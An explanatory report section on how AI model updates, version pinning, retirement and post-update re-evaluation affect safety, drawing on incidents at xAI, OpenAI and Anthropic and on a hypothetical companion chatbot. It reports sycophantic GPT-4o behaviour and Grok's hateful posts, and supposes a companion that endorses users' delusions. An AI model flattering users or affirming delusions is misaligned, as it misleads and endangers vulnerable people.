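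xAI had promised stricter controls less than two months before. After an update on May 14, Grok engaged in Holocaust denial, and the company blamed an "unauthorized modification". It said that in future nobody would be able to modify Grok's prompts without review. In questions published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, senators asked which checks xAI had actually introduced. A rule that covered only edits to the prompts might have missed the July change anyway, because that was a change to the code that selected them.

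### Anthropic's serving faults of 2025

A drop in answer quality can be harder to notice than Nazi slogans on a public account. Anthropic took about a month to find and fix the three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025. None of the bugs involved retraining the model.

McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic's own account, dates the first bug to August 5, when a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for an upcoming feature, support for much longer inputs. The error affected about 0.8% of these requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the error far more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

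Misrouting affected a larger share of users than of requests. About 30% of Claude Code's users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 100 requests would have a 55% chance of at least one error. In practice, a smaller group of users was affected much more heavily, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually followed it. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds were mostly unaffected. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

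The second bug appeared on August 25, when Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use Google's TPU chips. These servers occasionally gave a high probability to a token that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters.

The third bug came from an attempt to improve how the servers choose each token. The servers calculate a probability for every candidate and then choose among the likeliest. To save time, they used an approximate method to find the likeliest candidates, but a fault in the compiler (the program that translates code for the chip) sometimes made this method drop the most probable one. Anthropic had been using a workaround since December 2024 for what looked like a smaller problem. Its engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the compiler fault. Whether the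 bug appeared depended on unrelated factors, such as whether debugging tools were running.

Users noticed the decline, but Anthropic's tests did not detect it. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a benchmark score may hardly change. Another was privacy, because Anthropic's engineers have limited access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback (Anthropic, quoted in Willison, 2025). The companion's provider would have a worse version of this problem, because people tell a companion things they would never want an engineer to read. Complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

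Anthropic announced on September 9 that it had resolved two issues, and reported three days later that the second had also affected Claude Opus 3. It reversed the token selection change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though it had not reproduced the fault there. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one that is slightly less efficient, and promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on the servers that customers use.

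Mike Hearn, a commenter in InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), thought Anthropic's approach relied too heavily on testing the model's answers. He was struck by the apparent absence of *unit tests*, which automatically check small pieces of code. The criticism seems fair for the third bug. A test comparing the fast method's first choice with the exact method's could catch the error directly, if it happened to recreate the conditions in which the bug appeared.

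### Claude Code in spring 2026

Users complained about Claude again in March and April 2026, mainly about the programming assistant Claude Code. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model: a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, an instruction that limited the length of replies, and a third change that was deliberate.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default level of reasoning from high to medium because long pauses sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium reasoning had produced slightly less intelligent answers and much shorter waits for most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside the program and later added reminders that users could choose a higher setting, but most kept the default and many were unhappy with the results. Anthropic reversed the decision on April 7. The tests had detected the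 regression, but the company had underestimated how much users would mind.

The reasoning bug lasted from March 26 to April 10. Staff had trouble reproducing it because of two unrelated experiments, one of which suppressed the bug in most sessions. The bug also prevented the servers from reusing stored text, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the relevant code repositories, but the older Opus 4.6 did not find it.

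Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, analyzed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the assistant had begun to edit code more often without first researching the problem. The postmortem doesn't confirm all of Laurenzo's claims, but the symptoms broadly match. An integrator that keeps detailed records could detect a regression in the same way, without access to the model.

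The slow diagnosis damaged users' trust. In mid-April, Anthropic declined to answer specific questions on the record from Fortune (2026). After the postmortem appeared on April 23, Fortune (2026) reported that some users had canceled their subscriptions and that others felt "gaslit" by the company's earlier responses. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits and said that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code.

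The 2025 reforms evidently didn't prevent this, though they may have helped a little. In 2026 Anthropic could immediately rule out a fault in its API and model servers, where the previous year's bugs had been. The new faults were in the product built on those systems.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu without advance notice. Many people protested. Some who had used GPT-4o daily for company or emotional support called GPT-5 cold and compared losing GPT-4o to losing a friend. Within days, OpenAI let paying subscribers choose GPT-4o again.

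OpenAI presented GPT-5 as less sycophantic, and nothing had malfunctioned when its replies disappointed devoted users. Such a reply might be what the company wanted, so a reviewer could mark it as an improvement while the user experienced it as a regression. The companion's provider should expect the same reaction to the June snapshot, particularly from users whose beliefs the March snapshot endorsed.

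The safety argument for replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was weaker in August than it later became. GPT-5 models did badly in August and much better by October, both in Kirgis and colleagues' comparison and in OpenAI's test of replies to signs of psychosis and mania. Users who lost GPT-4o in August therefore had a familiar companion replaced by a model that still handled some of the most dangerous conversations badly.

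OpenAI could easily restore GPT-4o because it was still selling access to the model through its API. Restoring the model also brought back its old risks, although OpenAI may have reduced them by rerouting sensitive conversations starting in September. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about two weeks after announcing the date. By then, several lawsuits had blamed the model for users' deaths and delusions.

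OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so this could be several hundred thousand people. The figure understates how many wanted to keep the model, since people without a subscription couldn't select it.

### Layers, tests and rollback

The table compares these cases. The durations run from the start of each release to the main fix, and some users had the problem for less time.

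| Case | What changed | Did tests before release detect it? | Duration | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | Weights | Testers sensed a problem, but no test measured it | About 5 days | Rollback |
| Grok's posts | Instructions, through a code change | Apparently not | 16 hours | Replies disabled, instructions deleted |
| Claude sent to the wrong servers | Routing | No | About a month | Corrected routing |
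| Claude's stray characters | Server configuration | No | 3 to 8 days | Rollback |
| Claude's dropped tokens | Serving software | No | About 10 to 18 days | Rollback, then an exact method |
| Claude Code's reduced reasoning | Default setting | Yes, as a slight loss | 34 days | Old default restored |
| Claude Code's discarded reasoning | Product code | No | 15 days | Corrected code |
| Claude Code's shorter replies | System prompt | No, but a broader set did later | 4 days | Instruction removed |
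| GPT-4o's first withdrawal | Whole model | Not a malfunction | Days | Old model restored for subscribers |

Most of these failures didn't involve the weights, so a company that tests only newly trained models would miss them. Existing tests might have caught some of the faults. Anthropic, for example, had an evaluation that could detect the effect of the shorter replies but hadn't run it before release. To catch the flattery, OpenAI would have needed a new test or more willingness to trust its experts.

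In every case, the company could undo the change because it ran the system itself and still had the earlier version or setting. The reversal was usually quick, and most of the delay came from noticing the fault and finding its cause. xAI saw the hateful posts within hours, OpenAI recognized the flattery within days, and Anthropic took weeks to explain a small decline in quality that varied from user to user.

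The companion's regression would probably be harder to notice than any of these, because the woman who is really being followed gets a calm, plausible reply in a private conversation. She may not complain, and hardly anyone else will have had the same conversation. Rolling back would also be worse for the provider than it was for OpenAI in April 2025, because its March snapshot endorses delusions.

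These cases don't show how often updates go wrong, or which layer causes the most trouble. Companies tend to write postmortems about faults that attracted attention and that they could explain, and each company is describing its own conduct. Unnoticed faults produce no postmortem, and a fault caught in time may produce only a short announcement. For example, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. The April postmortem explains one bad update in detail but provides no evidence that the others were harmless.

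## Version pinning, retirement dates and copies the developer cannot update

Customers pin a version through the model name their software sends with each API request. The integrator's software specifies the March snapshot. Switching it to the alias, which now points to the June snapshot, could be as simple as editing a line of code.

It isn't always obvious whether a model name is a snapshot or an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929" is a snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for it. But "claude-sonnet-4-6" is also a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation. Even Abraham and Bucknall, who study version names, give it as an example of an alias. On its cloud platform, Google listed "gemini-2.5-pro" as both an alias and the stable version the alias refers to.

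Customers who use an alias may get little warning of a change. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, in 2025 the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of releasing it. Google promises two weeks' notice by email before it changes the model behind a name such as "gemini-flash-latest".

### What can change behind a pinned name

Pinning a model version fixes its weights but not the systems that serve it. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration of an existing identifier, but it may change the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic that chooses each token. It tells customers that if a stable model starts behaving differently, such a change is the most likely cause. The three bugs of August and September 2025 were all in these serving systems, so pinning Claude Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from them.

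The numerical precision of the weights can also change. Of the seven hosting companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI publishes the precision at which it serves each model. A customer of the other six could pin an identifier and not learn that the host had switched to a more compressed copy. All nine providers in the study apply their usage policies to the whole service rather than to specific versions, so the rules can change while the snapshot stays the same.

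The provider could put its new delusion classifier in front of the March snapshot, which would protect the wellbeing service's clients even if the integrator never switched. But the classifier might also interrupt clients' prayers, and the integrator's March tests would not show this because the classifier did not exist then.

### How long a snapshot lasts

Pinning is also temporary, because providers retire old models to free computing capacity for new ones. The notice they give varies considerably.

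OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but reserves the right to give less for safety or compliance reasons. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, on October 14, 2026, although the model appears to be generally available. An alias can disappear along with its snapshot. Both "gpt-5" and the dated snapshot behind it are due to stop working on December 11, 2026.

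Fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models retire with the model they came from. From January 6, 2027, even existing customers of OpenAI's self-service fine-tuning will be unable to start new training jobs. An integrator that had trained an older model to match its counseling style could keep using the fine-tuned version until the older model retires, but it could not repeat the training on the replacement through the same service.

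In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring publicly released models. On September 30, 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on November 30, about 14 months after the date in the snapshot's name. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for most current models, so customers have some idea of how long a version will last when they decide whether to build on it.

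Google's Gemini API redirects requests for some retired model names to newer models. Google recommends that most production apps use a specific stable model, and says such models "usually don't change". But Google's changelog for October 8, 2026 records that requests for "gemini-3.7-flash" now go to "gemini-3.8-flash". The older model had been generally available for only eight weeks. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, lists a similar change for December 15, when requests for Gemini 4 Argon will go to Gemini 4 Carbon, nine weeks after Argon's general release. Google warns that Carbon can use more reasoning on complex tasks, which may make replies slower and more expensive.

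Google announces these changes with names and dates, but a customer who misses the announcement may get different answers without seeing an error. The practice also seems to vary within Google. On November 16, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model, so the same name may refer to different models on two Google services.

Microsoft says customers of its Azure cloud can set a model deployment to upgrade when a new default version appears, to upgrade when the current version expires, or never to upgrade automatically. With the last setting, the deployment returns errors after the model retires. For high-risk or regulated uses, Microsoft recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification. It also says an automatic upgrade can happen before the new version is separately available in the customer's region, which could make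 it hard to test the version there first.

| Service | How customers fix a version | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Dated snapshot | 6 months, 3 for specialized variants, possibly 2 weeks for previews | Fail |
| Anthropic API | Model identifier | 60 days | Fail |
| Google Gemini API | Stable model name | 2 weeks for previews, up to about 4 weeks in recent cases for stable models | Some go to a newer model |
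| Google Cloud | Stable model name | Date announced after the next stable version appears | Usually fail |
| Microsoft Azure | Setting that prevents upgrades | 30 days for previews, while other models normally last 18 months | Fail or go to a newer version, depending on the setting |

An error disrupts the service, but it lets the integrator's staff see that something has changed. Redirecting the request keeps the service running with a model they may never have tested. An error is probably better for a program that sorts invoices, but for a person in crisis waiting for a reply, it could be worse than an untested model, so the integrator would need a fallback in either case.

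Retiring a model can also force customers to accept a regression. Ma and colleagues compared OpenAI's text-davinci-003, due for retirement in January 2024, with its replacement. With the newer model, the accuracy of their most detailed prompt fell from 93.8% to 73.3% on general comments but rose from 64.4% to 77.0% on programming discussions. A company that moderated general comments could have avoided the drop in accuracy by pinning the older model, but only until OpenAI switched it off.

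### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall asked whether an outsider could connect a published safety result with the system that people use. They call this connection a chain of custody, a phrase usually applied to evidence in criminal cases. It consists of the identifier the API returns, the snapshot the provider evaluated, and the usage policy that governed that snapshot.

Their scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement and safety reports. They applied it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21, and put four further questions to the seven hosts. One researcher did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, using archived web pages where current ones were insufficient. A co-author then checked whether the more than 270 entries of evidence justified the scores.

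The nine providers averaged about 16 points out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. All nine use identifiers with a version or date, but only five document a snapshot that customers can pin, and only two publish a list of which snapshot each alias currently points to. No provider gives outsiders a way to check the served version against the safety report, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot uses.

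OpenAI's detailed safety report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its API offered a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report does not specify which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this problem by stating that it evaluated the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7. But some of its results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to look for danger, but those scores don't describe the model that customers receive.

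Even a precisely named snapshot requires customers to trust the provider, because the provider's server fills in the model name that the API returns. Replicate, one of the hosts, identifies each version by a *content hash*, a short code calculated from the files. Changing anything in the files changes the code, so a researcher who records the hash can return to the same version later. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies, but the company can't quietly assign the old hash to new files. A researcher who recorded only "deepseek-chat" could have been using any of its ten releases.

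The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so a low score doesn't mean a company changes its models recklessly. Meta's API was harder to assess because it was available only as a preview or through a waiting list for part of the study. The study also contradicts itself at least once, giving the number of providers that document changes in a version's behavior as four in one place and three in another. The finding that no provider offers outside verification is more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall specifically searched for counterexamples. They propose also requiring providers to disclose changes to filters, routing and other parts outside the weights.

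### Detecting an unannounced change

Outsiders can look for silent updates by sending the same prompts repeatedly and comparing the replies. Individual replies vary anyway, so they have to compare how often each reply occurs. Suppose a monitoring program asks a model a yes-or-no question n times on each of two days. A standard test calculates:

$$z = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{\sqrt{2\,\bar{p}\,(1-\bar{p})/n}}$$

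Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" replies on the two days, and p̄ is their average. The denominator is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. If the model had not changed, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about 5% of the time.

That threshold is too low for daily use. A program that ran the test every day for a year would raise about 18 false alarms. If an update reduced the true share of "yes" replies from 60% to 50%, a test with 200 replies on each day would also miss the change about half the time. A stricter threshold, with a 0.1% false alarm rate, would cause roughly one false alarm every three years but detect this change only 10% of the time. With 1,000 replies per day, the stricter test would detect it about 89% of the time.

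A program can do the same job with far fewer requests if the API returns *token probabilities*, the model's estimates of how likely each next token is. A single request might then show that the probability of "yes" had fallen from 0.60 to 0.50, which would otherwise take hundreds of replies to estimate. These probabilities can vary slightly even when the model is unchanged, so the program must first measure the normal variation. Abraham and Bucknall cite recent work on such methods, including *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*.

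However, Ma and colleagues found that many APIs do not provide these probabilities. Outsiders are also losing some control over randomness. Developers could once lower a setting called *temperature* to make a model's replies more consistent, but Anthropic removed this setting from its API version of October 21, 2026, and Google had marked it for removal in July. Without it, monitoring programs will probably need more replies to detect the same change.

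Contracts are also an obstacle, since six of the nine providers in the scorecard have terms that prohibit benchmarking or could plausibly be used against it. Cohere scored well on transparency, but its terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and news reports linked the decision partly to benchmarking.

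Detecting a change doesn't show what caused it or whether the model got better or worse. A new filter can alter replies as much as new weights can. A monitoring program also detects only changes in the replies to its own prompts, so even hourly monitoring could miss the companion's new reply to the woman who is being followed.

### Known flaws in pinned versions

Pinning protects the integrator's tested service and also lets researchers repeat an experiment or compare an old model with a new one. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers can no longer do this once it retires a model. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again someday, but the weights are little help to outside researchers who can't run them.

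The same stability keeps known flaws in use. OpenAI has removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but says developers can still call two of its 2024 snapshots through the API until January 14, 2027. A company could therefore still run a companion chatbot on GPT-4o, despite the model's poor record with delusional users. Anyone looking for weaker safeguards can also request an old snapshot by name.

Whether the provider should override a customer's choice depends largely on who the flaw harms. If the March snapshot writes clumsy prose, the integrator can weigh that against the drawbacks of switching. If it reinforces delusions, it harms clients who never chose the snapshot and don't know what one is. The provider then has a much stronger reason to set a short deadline, and OpenAI's policy explicitly allows one.

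### An integrator that stays on the March snapshot

Suppose the companion launches in March 2027. In June, the provider releases the repaired snapshot, moves the alias to it and emails every customer still using the March version. The integrator tries the June snapshot and finds that its replies cast doubt on some clients' true accounts of being stalked. The integrator therefore stays on the March snapshot until the provider releases something better. In September, one of its clients is admitted to hospital with psychosis after weeks of discussing coded messages with the app.

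The integrator could have switched versions, added its own instructions about delusions, or used the June snapshot only for conversations that showed signs of delusions. The provider could not rewrite the integrator's system prompt, but it could have put a classifier in front of the March snapshot or retired it.

The client could sue either company under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The provider would reply that it had supplied a fix and the integrator had declined to use it. Recital 51 gives this argument some support. It says a manufacturer should not be liable for a missing security update if installing it was beyond the manufacturer's control, for example because the product's owner failed to install an update supplied for safety.

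The argument works well for a program on someone else's computer, but poorly for a hosted model. The March snapshot runs on the provider's servers, so the provider could have stopped serving it at any time. The snapshot also had the flaw from the start, so the client could sue over the original defect without mentioning the missing update. The provider might add that choosing a version is part of the integrator's design, for which the maker of a component isn't responsible. That argument seems weak too, because the defect is in the model.

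The integrator would also be in a difficult position. Before June it could say that only the provider could retrain the model, but after that it knew it had a fix available. Its concern about stalking victims was reasonable, and a court might consider it when deciding what the public could expect from the app. But with no grace period for testing, the integrator would have to explain why it took none of the smaller precautions. Its clients could also demand a repair under consumer law, and it could no longer easily claim that repair was impossible.

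The contract between the two companies might require the integrator to switch within 30 days of a safety notice and to compensate the provider for claims caused by a delay. In return, the provider might have to offer the new snapshot for testing before the deadline and fix serious regressions that the integrator reports. The Cyber Resilience Act's rule on older versions would also affect who had to keep fixing security vulnerabilities in the March snapshot.

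On balance, leaving the March snapshot available is riskier for the provider than annoying the integrator. The safest course is probably to add the classifier immediately, announce a retirement date a few weeks away and help the integrator test the replacement. These are predictions from the text of the directive, since no court has yet applied it to a pinned model.

### Models on other companies' servers

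A developer has less control when another company hosts its model, because the host may set its own retirement dates and adopt new snapshots late. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed it for another 143 days, until September 10. Cohere retired an early version of its Command R model in September 2025, about eleven months before Bedrock's retirement date of August 2026.

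A host sometimes retires a model before the developer does. In mid-2026, Microsoft gave October 14 as GPT-4.1's retirement date on Azure, three months before OpenAI's own date. An integrator that reads only the developer's announcements could lose its model unexpectedly, or wrongly assume that a flawed version was no longer in use anywhere.

Hosts also treat old version names differently. Groq automatically sends requests for some older versions of Meta's Llama to newer ones. Replicate keeps old versions available under their content hashes, which helps researchers reproduce experiments but also keeps any flaws in those versions available. If the companion's provider licensed the March snapshot to several hosts, it would need a contractual right to make each one withdraw it, and a way to check that they had.

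### Downloaded weights

If the provider had published the March weights for anyone to download, it could not retire them. It could release the June weights, delete the March files from the download page and add a warning there. But people who already had the March files could still run them, pass them on, or fine-tune them and publish the result under a new name. The provider might not know who these people were, and its classifiers would protect their users only if these people installed them.

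Downloaded weights are pinned more securely than any hosted snapshot. Nobody can change them remotely, and the owner can calculate a hash to confirm that the files are the same as before. Abraham and Bucknall treat silent updates as a problem of hosted services, so they left models available only as downloads out of their scorecard. Researchers could still run the March weights years later to study why the model endorsed delusions.

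The permanence also changes who can fix the flaw. An integrator running its own copy would have to install the June weights itself, then repeat any fine-tuning it had done on the March ones. If it didn't, the provider's argument from Recital 51 could be more persuasive than in the hosted case, because installation would be beyond the provider's control. The provider might still be liable, since the flaw was in the weights when it published them. The outcome could depend largely on whether a court thought the provider's control ended with the download or continued because the provider could release new versions. If control ended in March, the provider could argue that nobody could have discovered the flaw by then. The exemption for non-commercial open-source software would still apply.

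Regulators would face a similar limit. An authority could order the provider to stop distributing the March weights and act against businesses it knew were using them, but it could not find every private copy. The developer therefore has to look for flaws that could cause serious harm before publishing the weights, because a later fix reaches only people who choose to install it.

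## Re-evaluation after an update

*Re-evaluation* means repeating safety or capability tests after an update. A provider that hosts its own model can correct a bad update after release, but only once it discovers the problem. Re-evaluation of the companion's June snapshot should begin before anyone outside the company uses it and continue for some weeks after it reaches all users.

### From a proposed change to full release

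The provider should first write down what the patch should change and what it should leave alone. The June snapshot should stop endorsing delusions, but it should still take plausible reports of stalking seriously, talk normally about prayer and refuse the same harmful requests as before. The provider should also decide before testing which results would block the release, because staff who have spent two months on a patch may find reasons to excuse a bad score.

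The next step is to run a *regression suite*, a fixed set of test cases that developers use on every version. Because the cases stay the same, the provider can compare the June version with the March one. The suite should include ordinary conversations, very long ones, harmful requests and cases from past incidents. Each confirmed complaint should become a new case, so that the provider will notice if the flaw returns.

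A fixed suite gradually becomes less useful as users change and developers learn what is in it. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, a proposal for measuring deployed AI systems, therefore recommend also testing each update on a fresh set that reflects new kinds of requests. They suggest a simple measure of how much an update changes the system's decisions:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr_{x}\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

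Here g is the type of outcome a snapshot produces for request x, such as answering, declining or passing the conversation to a person. Suppose the outcome type differs in only 40 of 1,000 conversations, which the March snapshot handled alone and the June snapshot sends to a counselor. D is then 4%. The change may be an improvement, but staff should read those 40 conversations. D can't detect a change in what an answer says, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. Both snapshots answer the woman whose former partner is following her, so D would count her case as unchanged.

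The provider also needs new tests aimed at the patch. Some should check that it works in other languages, in roleplay and after hundreds of messages. Others should check that it doesn't disrupt conversations that only resemble the problem. For a patch against delusions, these include true reports of being followed, accounts of religious experiences and plots for thrillers. These tests matter at least as much, because the patch is most likely to overcorrect in such conversations.

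Experts should then talk freely with the model. For the companion, they might include psychiatrists, advocates for stalking victims and people who have recovered from psychosis. OpenAI's testers sensed a problem with the flattering GPT-4o update even though the company had no test for sycophancy. The provider should therefore decide in advance that an expert's unease can delay the release.

The developer then releases the update in stages, perhaps to staff, then to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. Limited use can expose problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out a similar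 order for new models, from isolated research environments to closely monitored internal use and then public release.

The provider should assign each user to one version so that the companion's personality doesn't change mid-conversation. It should compare users on the June version with an equal number still on the March version, because complaints also rise and fall with the news and the day of the week.

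The provider also needs a rollback rule. Suppose 1% of users have 10,000 conversations a day and normally make 10 complaints a day. The provider might roll back the update if there are 20 or more complaints in a day. If the June snapshot is no worse than the March one, chance alone will trigger this rule on about 0.3% of days. But if the June snapshot doubles the true rate of complaints, the rule will trigger on only about half of days.

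The worst outcomes need a stricter rule. One confirmed case of the companion encouraging suicide should be enough to stop the rollout. Abbas and colleagues similarly set a maximum probability for each severe harm, which no benefit elsewhere can offset. They would apply each limit to every affected group separately, so that a good average can't hide a high failure rate among, say, stalking victims. The provider must also choose what to roll back to. Since the March version endorses delusions, the best choice is probably that version with the temporary classifier in front of it.

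### What integrators need to test for themselves

Because the same update can help one prompt and hurt another, the integrator has to test the wellbeing service itself.

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, lists six risks that such companies should test for, drawing partly on experience with an assistant in a clinical research platform. In the wellbeing service, they might look like this:

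- **Factual errors and omissions:** the app gives the wrong hours for a crisis line.
- **Harmful or out-of-scope advice:** it recommends a dose of medication.
- **Privacy and security failures:** it reveals one client's notes to another.
- **Bias:** it gives some groups of clients less thorough replies.
- **Instability:** its answers get worse after a change to the model, the prompts or the documents.
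- **Misuse:** a client or an attacker persuades it to ignore its instructions.

Instability is easy to overlook because many software teams run their tests when their own code changes, and, as Zhou points out, a new model version can alter a product's behavior without any such change. The integrator should therefore run its tests on a schedule as well as after every announced update. A few hundred realistic conversations, with agreed standards for a good reply, would be a reasonable start.

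Re-evaluation after an update should test the whole service, not just the model. Abbas and colleagues warn that a system can fail even when each of its components scores well. For example, a router might send most conversations to the right model but the most dangerous ones to the cheapest model.

### Deciding whether the new version is better

In the earlier example, the June snapshot broke 30 of the 1,000 test conversations (the negative flips) and fixed 50. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could easily produce such a difference. It ignores the 920 conversations in which both versions passed or both failed. If the versions were equally good, each of the other 80 would be as likely to get worse as to get better, like 80 tosses of a coin. With b conversations broken and c fixed, the statistic is:

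$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(30-50)^2}{30+50} = 5$$

If the versions were equally good, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level, and the June version is probably better overall on conversations like these.

The 30 failures may still be unacceptable. If they all came from the 40 conversations with people in real danger, and June fixed no failures in that group, the group's statistic would be 30, which is very strong evidence that June is worse for them. Staff should read all 30 and run each one several more times, because some may have failed by chance. They should then look for a shared cause and decide whether to fix the failures, accept them or block the release.

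A result that isn't significant can be just as misleading. If an update broke 300 conversations and fixed 320 in a larger test, the net gain would still be 20, but the statistic would be only 0.65. The provider might conclude that little had changed, even though 300 conversations had got worse.

The formula is also unreliable for small numbers. With five conversations broken and none fixed, it again gives 5. But five coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time, so an exact calculation just misses the usual 5% threshold for significance. It would still be foolish to ignore the five conversations if they involved suicidal users.

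Checking many subjects separately can cause false alarms. If the provider runs 20 independent comparisons between versions that don't really differ, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The provider can guard against this by using new cases to retest any subject that seems to have changed.

### Ruling out rare failures

For the most serious failures, the provider wants to see none at all, but a clean test doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the model fails with probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

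$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a model completes a number of trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 divided by that number, a result known as the *rule of three*. The bound is about 1% after 300 trials and about 0.1% after 3,000. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 trials if none fail, and about 47,000 if one does.

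The calculation assumes that the judge detects every failure. If an automated judge misses a fifth of them, the provider needs about 37,500 clean trials instead of 30,000. People could check the results instead, but at two minutes each, 30,000 conversations would take 1,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Rewording each of 50 stories 600 times produces 30,000 conversations, but they provide much less evidence than 30,000 independent ones.

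A staged release can't supply this evidence either. The companion in the earlier example handled a million conversations a day, of which 1,000 involved delusions. A release to 1% of users would produce about ten of those a day, so collecting 30,000 would take more than eight years. The provider has to rely mostly on simulated conversations to find rare failures, and use the staged release to find more common failures that nobody thought to simulate.

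### When a patch can't wait

Suppose the March snapshot endorses the delusion in 300 of those 1,000 daily conversations, and the June snapshot would do so in 50. A six-week delay for full testing would mean about 10,500 more conversations in which the companion endorses a delusion. The provider can't put a similar number on the harm an untested June snapshot might do, but it can't assume that waiting is the safe choice.

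It makes sense to test for the worst possible side effects first, by checking how the model responds to suicidal users and true reports of danger, and whether it still refuses harmful requests. A computer can run and score 3,000 simulated conversations within hours. If none of them fail, the provider can rule out a failure rate much above 0.1%. It could then release June to a small group, keep the classifier running and finish the other tests. It should set a deadline for those tests, because the pressure to finish them will fade once the complaints stop.

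Anthropic described a similar approach in non-binding plans for handling new jailbreaks, published in 2024 and reproduced in Anthropic (2026). Under the plans, the company would start patching quickly, and if a patch couldn't be ready immediately, it could adjust the model's prompting as a stopgap. The plans still included retraining, validating and testing the classifiers. A prompt change is easy to reverse, which is a good reason to accept less testing for it than for new weights.

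### Triggers in company safety frameworks

The largest AI developers publish frameworks that specify when they will test a model again. These frameworks cover extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. The company will publish a separate analysis sooner if it publicly releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than any whose relevant risks it has already publicly analyzed. It must also report noteworthy changes to safeguards described in a Risk Report, generally in a later Risk Report.

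An older, 2024 version of the policy also counted smaller improvements. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. The interval had previously been three months, but Anthropic found that this made teams prioritize frequent tests over better ones. A company that had to repeat its most demanding tests after every small edit would probably do them badly.

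OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards don't address. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but it covers incremental updates only if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". If a model is below the "High" threshold, versions that OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

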